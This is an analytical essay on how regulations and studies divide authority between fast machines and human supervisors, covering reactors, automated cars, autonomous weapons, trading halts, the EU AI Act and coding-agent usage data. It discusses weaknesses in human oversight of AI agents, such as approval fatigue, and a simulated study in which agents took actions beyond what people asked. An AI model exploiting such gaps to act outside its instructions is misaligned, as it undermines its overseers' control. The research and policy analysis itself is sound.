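At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the normal upper limit for the manoeuvre, takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. The car could therefore need more than half a kilometre to stop after prompting the driver to take over, or about 200 metres at 60 kilometres an hour. The minimum wait is 10 seconds at either speed, which suggests it reflects the driver's needs more than the car's motion.

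Physical conditions set the timing in other parts of the regulation. Before a planned motorway exit, the car must prompt the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the exit if the driver does not respond. For unexpected roadworks, it must prompt the driver as soon as it detects them. When a collision is imminent, the car brakes or swerves without waiting for the driver, and after a severe failure it may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre at once.

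The regulation also requires the car to check that a driver is present and available to take over. If the driver's seat is empty for one second, the car issues a transition demand. The car must also check for at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't find them, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it asks them to take over. The British reactor guide's requirements for training and clear alarms serve a similar purpose, but a car maker can't choose or train its drivers.

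Reactor operators get 30 minutes and drivers get 10 seconds, although both have to regain an understanding of something they were not controlling. One reason is that driving is simpler and more familiar. Another is that a car's safe default is to stop, which takes seconds, while a reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down. Regulators can accept a short wait if the machine can manage tolerably when no one responds. Stopping in a lane of fast traffic is barely tolerable, which is why the regulation has cars look for a better place if they can change lanes safely.

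Governments that apply the regulation can amend it together. In 2025, all 37 present for the vote approved *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), which tightened the rules on where cars may change lanes.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted a broader regulation, the first global rules for fully automated driving, with the support of the United States, China, the EU, Japan and Britain, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The rules have a version for each of two treaties. Members of the older treaty will recognise one another's approvals, but the United States and China belong only to the newer one, which has no such provision. The older treaty's version takes effect unless more than a fifth of its members object within six months, according to a United Nations notice (2026). Officials expect it to take effect in January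 2027.

UN News (2026) reports that new rules will require manufacturers to operate audited safety management systems, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor them on the road. *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under those rules from Regulation 157. The manufacturer's own evidence may therefore come to matter more than the 10 seconds.

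What happens when the time runs out is still under discussion. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a clarification, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. It would require the car to cancel the handover and bring itself to a minimal-risk condition if the user is not suitably engaged when the transition time expires. The machine would therefore keep control until it had some evidence that a person was ready to take it.

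### Weapons: fast defence and slow permission

The Pentagon's January 2023 reissue of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must normally review a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, once before formal development and again before troops receive it.

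One exemption from this review covers weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against time-critical attacks or saturation attacks, which send more weapons at once than the defenders can handle. The exemption therefore applies both when people have too little time to decide and when they face too many decisions at once. An operator has to supervise the weapon and be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage, and it may fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles.

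The directive doesn't define "time-critical" in seconds. It divides authority by stakes as well as speed, because exempt weapons must protect a place with people in it and must not target people. A weapon that targeted people would need the senior review however little time there was to act. Exempt weapons skip only that review and must still meet the requirements for testing and human judgment.

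Under the directive, a weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or ask the operator before continuing. When the time runs out, the weapon loses its permission to continue, whereas in a car the driver loses the chance to respond. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the Pentagon can revise it without Congress. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

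Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for dividing authority by speed. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so leaders who wanted to respond before it landed would have less time than British regulators give reactor operators to understand an alarm. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review still committed the country to keeping a person in the loop, even though speed alone would favour automation. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

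The American review covers actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as those that carry it out. The joint statement covers only the decision itself, so it doesn't address cases where a person decides within minutes using a machine's warning and list of options. It is also a political statement with no means of verification, so either government could abandon it without the other knowing.

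### Markets: pauses that end by themselves

US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 percent below its previous close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 percent. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m., when the market is close to shutting, but a fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day. Regulators introduced market-wide halts after the crash of 1987 and added automatic pauses for single shares after the "flash crash" of 2010.

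The single-share mechanism uses a band around the average price over the preceding five minutes. For large companies the band is normally 5 percent in either direction. If the best available price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes. The 15 seconds give trading programs time to bring in new orders, which may make a halt unnecessary. The five minutes give people time to check for news, cancel mistaken orders and decide what they think the share is worth.

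Exchanges and regulators chose the thresholds to balance the harm from a runaway price against the harm from preventing people from trading. The durations only roughly reflect human needs. None of these numbers is a physical limit; a market does not break at a 7 percent fall the way a power grid fails when its frequency drops too far. Exchanges propose changes, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, approves them.

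Trading normally restarts through an auction once the pause ends, and nobody has to certify that the cause has gone away. The pause gives people time to use their judgment but doesn't require them to, whereas the car waits for a person before moving again. The rules differ because a closed market prevents people from selling shares when they need cash, and waiting for unanimous confidence could keep it closed for days.

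Other controls apply to each order, since a pause cannot undo trades that have already happened. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to a market to run automatic checks that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that appear to be mistakes. The checks must stay under the broker's control, so clients cannot remove them.

European rules for trading firms are closer to the usual meaning of supervision. Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, firms that trade by algorithm must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages their programs send. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Firms must also have a *kill function* that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. After a strategy has been repeated a preset number of times, the trading system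 must shut off automatically until a designated employee turns it back on.

The five-second limit covers only the alarm, not the time a trader needs to understand the problem, and a program can send thousands of orders before anyone reads the alert. The repetition limit deals with this by counting the machine's actions, as some designs for AI agents do, and requires a person only to restart the machine. For whole markets, EU law requires exchanges to be able to halt or restrict trading when a price moves sharply in a short period, but lets each exchange set its own thresholds.

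### The EU AI Act: oversight without a clock

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The high-risk category includes many systems for hiring, credit, education and policing, and safety components in critical infrastructure. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

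Article 14 doesn't say how quickly any of this must happen. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and developers decide what that means, subject to the Act's conformity checks. One reason the Act sets no time limit is that it covers such different systems. A limit that suited software for marking exams would be useless for software protecting a power network. The Act does require a minimum number of people when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. At least two must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

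The Act originally set Article 14 to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Changing either the dates or the article requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

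A requirement for effective oversight still implies that supervisors need enough time to take over before harm becomes unavoidable. Developers could check this by adapting ONR's method for reactors. They would estimate when the system first signals trouble, how long a supervisor needs to understand the problem and act, and when the harm becomes unavoidable. The supervisor must be able to finish acting before that point, with some margin. If the system fails this test, the developer would have to slow it down, narrow its operating envelope or give it a safe default.

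This is easier for a single decision than for an agent that makes a long series of them. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) propose deciding on permission each time an agent tries to use a tool, such as a database or a payment service. They want people to be able to intervene while the work is running and contest the result afterwards. One of the main gaps they identify in existing designs is limiting the combined effect of many actions.

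### Physics, human ability and stakes

| Rule | Figure | Main reason for the boundary | Who can change it | When the time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British reactor guidance | About 30 minutes | Human error early in an accident | ONR, with exceptions for justified cases | Safety systems continue, and the safety case may rely on people |
| UN Regulation 157 | At least 10 seconds, except after severe failures | Human ability, with physics governing emergencies | Governments that apply it | The car stops |
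| US Directive 3000.09 | None | Speed and number of attacks, limited by stakes | The Pentagon | The weapon stops or asks |
| US and Chinese nuclear statements | None | Stakes | Each government | Not specified |
| US trading halts | 5 minutes for a share, 15 for the market | Price moves, with time for people to think | Exchanges, with the SEC's approval | Trading normally resumes |
| EU rules for trading firms | Alert within 5 seconds | Speed of trading programs | The European Commission, on technical advice | A person must restart a strategy that has hit its repetition limit |
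| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None | Stakes | The European Parliament and national governments | Not specified |

Physics explains why a machine must act first, but seldom why a rule sets a particular time. Engineers can calculate how fast a reactor loses water and what distance a car needs to stop. But the 30 minutes and the 10 seconds are time allowed for people to respond. Both are round figures, and ONR says its own is not a measurement. To justify either figure, a regulator would need evidence about how people perform when they suddenly have to take over from a machine.

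In these rules, high stakes are a reason to keep people's hands off a reactor's controls for half an hour, because an early mistake could be disastrous. With nuclear weapons, they are a reason to leave the decision to people even if they have only half an hour to make it. The cases differ because cooling an overheating core is right whatever anyone's politics and does little harm if it proves unnecessary, whereas launching a missile on a false warning is irreversible, and whether to launch on a true one is a question of values.

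None of these rules gives the choice of strategy to a machine. People fix the trigger, the limits and the default in advance, and the machine applies them. But most of the rules don't stop a company or government from choosing to hand over strategy. Article 14 applies to a list of high-risk uses that doesn't include deciding where a company should invest or which factories it should close, so a board could let software make those choices without breaching it. Of these rules, only the nuclear commitments reserve a particular decision for people because of what is at stake, and neither is a treaty.

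## Experiments on people supervising fast machines

UN rules give a driver at least ten seconds to take over from a car, and British guidance expects a reactor to need no action from its operators for about half an hour. Whether these times are long enough depends on how people perform when a machine suddenly hands them a problem. Researchers have studied this most often with drivers. Fewer studies have looked at whether people still judge a machine well after watching it for hours, a question that matters more for the supervised layer.

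### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. In a typical study, a person sits in a driving simulator while software drives, often watching a film or using a phone. Then the car signals them to take over, or a hazard appears, such as two crashed cars blocking the lane. Takeover time runs from that moment until the person brakes, steers or presses a button.

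People took 2.72 seconds on average to take over from the car, but the studies' 520 separate averages, one for each group and set of conditions, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one study, people braking for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. In the slowest, the car gave a 60-second countdown and people took over about a third of the way through.

To find out what causes the differences, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study, where everything else stayed the same.

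| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time before the car reaches the hazard or its limits | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and unoccupied | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds longer |
| Looking at something else with both hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
| A request to take over, compared with none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
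| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Warning by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and the type of warning come from only four or five studies each.

The first row is easy to misread. Drivers with more time take longer partly because they use it to check the mirrors or adjust the seat. A short takeover time can be a sign of danger, since drivers react fastest when they are about to crash, sometimes by braking or swerving violently. Age made no consistent difference, perhaps because older drivers make up for slower reactions with more caution.

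An average gives little information about the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues found that response times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, lists an experiment in which drivers were reading when the car signaled them to take over in light traffic. Younger drivers took 3.61 seconds on average (standard deviation 1.79) and older drivers took 4.33 seconds (standard deviation 1.84). If the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 18 percent of the younger drivers and 29 percent of the older ones had not yet steered or braked after five seconds, and about 1 percent of each group still had not after ten. These drivers faced no immediate danger, so some were probably taking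 their time. Even so, 1 percent of a million handovers is 10,000, so the UN regulation's automatic stop matters as much as the ten seconds it gives drivers to respond.

Takeover time is only the minimum warning a car should give. The studies that Liang and colleagues list recommend warnings of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, drivers in those studies took 2.65 seconds to start steering or braking, and the recommended warning left them another 6 seconds. Many researchers test a seven-second warning, but in one early experiment, drivers given seven seconds still had a poor grasp of what was happening around them.

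Longer warnings help only up to a point, because a driver who sees no reason to take over may treat the request as a false alarm. The right length also depends on speed, and one study found seven seconds suitable at 100 to 130 kilometres an hour but too long at 80. Liang and colleagues therefore want the car to use cameras and sensors in the wheel and pedals to predict how long the driver will need to take over, and to add a buffer for prediction errors. The division of authority between car and driver would then change from minute to minute. The approach is attractive, but it depends on accurate predictions for drowsy or distracted drivers, whose state is hardest to measure.

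### From simulators to real roads

Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. Drivers in a simulator don't fear for their lives, which may slow their responses, but participants also expect something to happen, which speeds them up. In 92 studies, the same people drove under several conditions, and people respond about a second faster the second time. A driver who has to take over once a year gets no such practice. Some averages leave out people who never responded. Zhang and colleagues think the direction of the effects may hold even where the exact times do not. They decline to recommend a safe warning time because crashes come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

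Records from real cars show faster responses. Liang and colleagues found that average response times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across four manufacturers, which reported 1,143 takeovers in total. Company test drivers are probably more attentive than someone watching a film, so the gap does not prove that simulator studies overestimate response times.

Response time doesn't measure whether the response works. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. The cars steered and controlled their speed, but the drivers had to watch the road, and they usually took over without being asked. Wang and Zhou measured danger by time to collision, the gap to the car in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it at 5 metres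 per second has a time to collision of 4 seconds.

In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the one in front when the driver took control. In 78.5 percent of these, the time to collision reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Half the conflicts ended within about 2.1 seconds, but roughly a quarter were unresolved after five seconds.

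This result partly reflects when people choose to take over. Drivers step in because a gap is closing, so it often keeps closing for a moment whatever they do, and nobody knows what the car would have done if left alone. Wang and Zhou's drivers also recorded their trips with openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software, so they may know more about automation than most drivers. The result still matters for any supervised machine, because a supervisor needs time to notice and understand a problem, and the correction then needs time to take effect. Most takeover studies stop timing when the driver first touches the brake.

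### When the machine chooses the action

A driver who takes over from an automated car can see the road, but the supervisor of a hospital or factory system often has to work out what the machine decided before correcting it. This gets harder as the machine does more of the job. A hospital system might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or give the drug through a pump. Researchers say the *degree of automation* rises when a machine takes over later steps or does more of any one step.

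In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the theory that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails. The theory is named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Onnasch, Wickens and two other researchers published the main evidence for it, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, in 2014.

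They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and then ranked the results. A correlation of +1 means that every step up in automation came with a higher result, and −1 that every step came with a lower one. The average correlation with performance was +0.51 across 16 experiments when the machine was working, and −0.34 across nine after it broke down and people had to do the job by hand. People's awareness of what was going on also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29), and so did their workload (−0.24).

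The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that compared machines that only analyse information with machines that also select the action. There the correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a failure. People seem to keep better track of the situation when they still have to choose the action than when they only approve it. However, the −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments, and these correlations show how consistently performance got worse, not by how much. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

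Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubted that such results apply to experts doing complicated work. They had licensed crews test the pressure relief system in a full nuclear plant simulator, and varied the computer's help from none through three levels of support. The crews' awareness rose with automation, and neither their workload nor their handling of failures changed as the theory predicts.

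Wickens and colleagues replied that the computer helping the crews never failed. The failure was in a plant valve, and a more capable assistant might well help people deal with that. The awareness test asked which readings were important, not what they were at that moment. The study did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it could easily have missed a real difference. The operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). Answering another critic, they argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so experiments on one cannot predict performance on the other.

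The point about the valve is the most important criticism, because the danger in supervising a machine is that the machine itself will be wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning did show that more automation need not leave trained crews ignorant of their plant. But AI agents both select actions and carry them out, which puts them on the worse side of the line in the 2014 analysis. Neither side's experiments settle how badly a trained professional would cope when an agent fails.

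### Watching and approving

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, ran the classic experiment on keeping watch for long periods in the 1940s, after wartime radar operators had missed signals late in their shifts. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps, one a second, for two hours. They had to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. People who supervise a reliable machine have a similar job, since almost everything they see is normal.

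Automation bias is a separate problem because it affects people who are paying attention. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students did a simplified flying task. Some had a computer that monitored the instruments and warned them of events, and all of them could see the instruments, which were always right. When the computer failed to report an event, students who had it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one. When the computer recommended a wrong action, they followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

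Physical danger doesn't eliminate this problem. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* reports that in an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30 percent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

In February 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school coined the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's judgement as one's own. In three experiments, they gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that they had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no chatbot, those who had one scored 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when people earned money for correct answers.

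On those figures, the chatbot raises the average score whenever it is right more than 37.5 percent of the time, since 25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625. A person can therefore do better overall with the machine and still be poor at catching its errors, which an organisation would miss if it measured only the combined score.

Puzzles differ from approving an agent's actions, where the reviewer may face dozens of requests while trying to get their own work done. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe approval fatigue, in which users stop reading what they approve. They cite a study of experienced developers who took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and are often reasonable, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or when nobody wrote a test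 for the mistake it made.

### Whether supervising wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that reviewers lose their skills, drawing on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Operators of a reliable machine get little practice, so they are least prepared in the rare cases when they have to intervene. With AI agents, people also skip the work that would have taught them the job, so a junior employee may never become competent to review that work.

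They also describe a feedback loop in training. Developers often train and evaluate AI using people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will produce more such output, which makes careful review harder still. This prediction is plausible, but no experiment has yet confirmed it from end to end.

Their paper is a position paper with no experiments of its own, and the evidence it cites varies in relevance. One study, for example, found weaker connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a chatbot. That may be relevant to learning to write, but it is weak evidence about a security analyst reviewing alerts. The case for skill loss is stronger in fields with a longer history of automation. Airlines, for instance, encourage pilots to fly by hand sometimes to keep their skills, according to the Straits Times article.

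*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people's adaptation to search engines is a poor guide to how they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns something to read, whereas an agent acts and its user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. It also argues that better explanations won't solve the problem, because few users read them closely and a wrong explanation can make people trust a wrong answer more. Mitchell and her co-authors do think design and training can help, and they propose many measures. A reviewer might record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or review a finished batch of work instead of approving every step. Employers can rotate staff, enforce breaks, have people regularly do the job without AI, and keep reviewers' pay independent of how much they approve.

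An organisation can gather the missing evidence by planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches. If a reviewer misses 10 of 50, the estimated miss rate is 20 percent, with a margin of about 11 points either way. Planting errors may also help the reviewer catch real ones, because people watching for a signal usually detect frequent signals better than rare ones. But the method is a form of workplace surveillance, and someone has to make sure that no planted error reaches a customer.

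Some remedies measurably speed up people's reactions. In the driving studies, drivers who had taken over once before responded a second faster, and a warning that people could hear or feel saved more than a second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that preparing and training drivers may achieve more than inventing new kinds of warning. Improving judgement is harder than speeding up reactions. Measures that force people to think for themselves can reduce over-reliance on AI, but early evidence suggests that users like such systems less, which gives companies competing for customers a reason to leave the measures out.

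### Five seconds before a lethal engagement

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes the most specific attempt to turn this research into a rule. It proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack itself. ARI wants Congress to set this minimum because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without saying how much time judgement takes. In ARI's example, a naval officer sees a target with a confidence score of 94 percent and has time to read the score but not to ask about the remaining 6 percent uncertainty.

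ARI derives the five seconds from three figures. According to ARI, studies of drivers show that people can't form even a minimal understanding of a situation in less than about three seconds. Understanding improves up to about seven seconds and little after that, and five is the middle of this range. ARI takes an upper limit of ten seconds from research on telling friend from foe in combat, where delays of about that length made identification much less effective.

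The ten-second figure comes from research in which updates to the positions shown to soldiers were delayed, so they were working with old information. It doesn't measure what ARI needs, because an operator whose screen stays current during a five-second wait does not have that problem. How much the wait matters depends on what the target can do in the meantime. A fast boat at 40 knots covers about 100 metres in five seconds, and a missile at twice the speed of sound covers more than three kilometres.

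The driving figures are more relevant, but they support a minimum longer than five seconds. Five seconds is at the bottom of the range of warning times recommended in Liang and colleagues' review, and in one experiment even seven seconds left drivers with a poor grasp of the situation. Drivers also have advantages that weapons operators lack, since most have years of practice, can see the hazard through the windscreen, and can correct a bad first move. An operator looking at a confidence score may not be able to see what it leaves out, and nobody can correct a strike after impact. Takeover time also measures when a person starts to act, while an operator has to decide whether the machine is right. Automation bias suggests that many operators will agree with the machine however long they have.

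Operators on watch may react faster than the drivers studied, because they are trained and expect recommendations, and practice and expectation both make drivers faster. But reaction time is not what limits an officer checking whether a radio signal really comes from the boat in the picture, which could take minutes. ARI calls its figure a floor and wants longer windows where civilians are close, the target is ambiguous or the action is hard to reverse. The risk is that a legal minimum becomes the usual practice, and that an approval given after six seconds then counts as proof of human judgement.

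A delay also doesn't guarantee attention. If a system recommends a new target every two seconds, it can delay each strike by the required five seconds and still leave the operator only two seconds to spend on each. Giving the operator all five would require a limit of 12 recommendations a minute per person. ARI's proposal doesn't include such a limit or specify whether a strike proceeds if the operator hasn't responded after five seconds. Automation bias would be a much greater risk in a system that fires unless someone objects than in one that waits for approval.

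ARI exempts weapons that intercept incoming munitions, such as the Trophy and Iron Fist systems that protect vehicles from rockets, because there is no time to wait. Commanders could also waive the delay for operational need. Both provisions are sensible, but the exemption depends on the machine identifying the target correctly. In support of the delay, ARI cites a 2003 accident in which a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after classifying it as an incoming missile. An exemption for missiles might therefore have removed the five-second delay in that case. The operator already had almost ten seconds, and ARI accepts that a five-second delay alone would not have fixed the problem.

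The main objection is that an adversary without the delay would shoot first, and ARI concedes that a five-second minimum would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that engage at machine speed. It replies that American forces already operate with delays from slow communications, and that even the fast Aegis and Patriot systems give supervisors a few seconds. But by ARI's own account those windows are in the low single digits of seconds, so some would have to be lengthened to meet the minimum.

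The disadvantage is smallest for targets that people choose well in advance, such as a building or a parked vehicle, where five seconds is a tiny part of the time between finding and striking the target. It is greatest against incoming missiles, which the proposal exempts. Fights between armed drones, or between a ship and a fast boat about to fire, fall in the middle. In these, a few seconds may decide who survives, and the machine is choosing to attack a vehicle that may have people in it. Commanders would have good reason to use the waiver in such fights, so the law would need to limit how long a waiver lasts and require a record of each one. Otherwise, the five-second minimum would apply mainly where forces already have plenty of time.

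## What working systems show about how the layers are used

Experiments on supervision usually last an hour or two, and the participants know someone is studying them. Records from systems in daily use cover months of ordinary work. But users choose how closely to supervise, so the records can show that experienced users behave differently, but not that experience changed them. Most of the figures also come from companies that sell the systems.

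### Coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user before it changes files or runs commands, though users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

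Experienced users also interrupted more, stopping the agent in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it about ten times. A turn starts with an instruction and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Newcomers check each step beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

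This is plausible, but other explanations also fit the data. Anthropic points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that some of the change may come from people adjusting a default setting. The users in the approval data all signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent from the start. The averages could also combine different people, some who approve everything and others who interrupt.

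People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone caught a dangerous mistake. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They still let 91 percent of turns run without interruption.

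The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months. The longest turns did grow, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026 before falling somewhat. The rise was smooth across new model releases, which suggests that users' habits were changing as well as the models' abilities.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) later examined who makes which decisions in about 400,000 sessions. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and about 16 when Claude also did most of the planning.

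If a typical 45-second turn contained ten actions, the agent would act every four or five seconds. This is a rough estimate because it combines figures from two studies. At that pace, a person can follow the general direction of the work but can hardly judge each command. The division between planning and execution resembles the one between strategic and fast layers, although planning a program may take only minutes. Claude also made about 30 percent of the planning decisions, and the study excluded sessions that run without a person present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use.

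Claude Code also escalates decisions to the user on its own. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In about a third of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

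The company also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 percent, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. If the 0.8 percent figure is right, a rule that sent only irreversible actions to a person would rarely interrupt anyone. But Claude classified the actions, and it often saw human involvement where there was none and could not tell real actions from tests. Human involvement was also lower on complex tasks, which are harder to check, at 67 percent compared with 87 percent on the simplest tasks.

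### Whether people read what they approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's approval requests, and that the company now offers a mode in which software makes those decisions. Most of the requests may be harmless, so the high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading them. To find out, someone has to ask the users or test them.

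*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but 64 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share who did so ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools.

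Of the developers who carefully reviewed the finished code, 61 percent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Checking actions can catch harm that code review misses, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they used more safeguards. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people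 had used agents.

The sample was not representative, and the answers describe what people remember or admit. But developers had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness. The survey weakens the reassuring interpretation of Anthropic's data because it suggests that many people who approve by hand don't watch closely, even if those who approve automatically do.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled comparison by a researcher named Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action, some relied on an AI reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance. The rules stopped fewer of the actions that went beyond what the person had asked for than either of the other methods did. People explicitly approved most of those actions while the agent was running. This is a problem for proposals that ask people to write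 an operating envelope and then let the machine act within it, since the rules people wrote in the experiment evidently had gaps. A company's lawyers might write better rules if they had more time.

### Other developers' data

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) is a paper on OpenAI's agent, Codex, by OpenAI staff and two academics whom the company paid as contractors. It reports that the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. The heaviest one percent of users there ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, or roughly three agents around the clock. A person who spent a ten-hour day only supervising could give each of those agent-hours about eight minutes.

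In the week before, 28.6 percent of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once at some point. Outside the company, about two-thirds of users never ran two at a time. OpenAI's employees have unlimited use, plenty of training and an employer that wants the product to succeed, so their usage is better evidence of where supervision may be heading than of where it is now. The paper measures running time, not approvals or interruptions, so it doesn't show whether anyone looked at the work done in the 71 hours.

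*SWE-chat* (2026) independently found a similar but less dramatic pattern in coding sessions collected from people working on real projects. In most sessions the agent wrote either all of the code or none of it, and sessions where it wrote all of it were becoming more common. But it was still far from normal for an agent to finish a job from a single instruction.

Anthropic describes a *deployment overhang*, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, make similar arguments. All three companies earn more when customers delegate more. The gap may also reflect good judgement by users, who bear the consequences of failures that benchmarks don't count.

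### Robotaxis

A driverless car can't wait for a person before it brakes, so companies keep the driving in the fast layer and have people answer questions remotely. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator who is critical of the industry, asked seven companies how this works, and they replied by letter.

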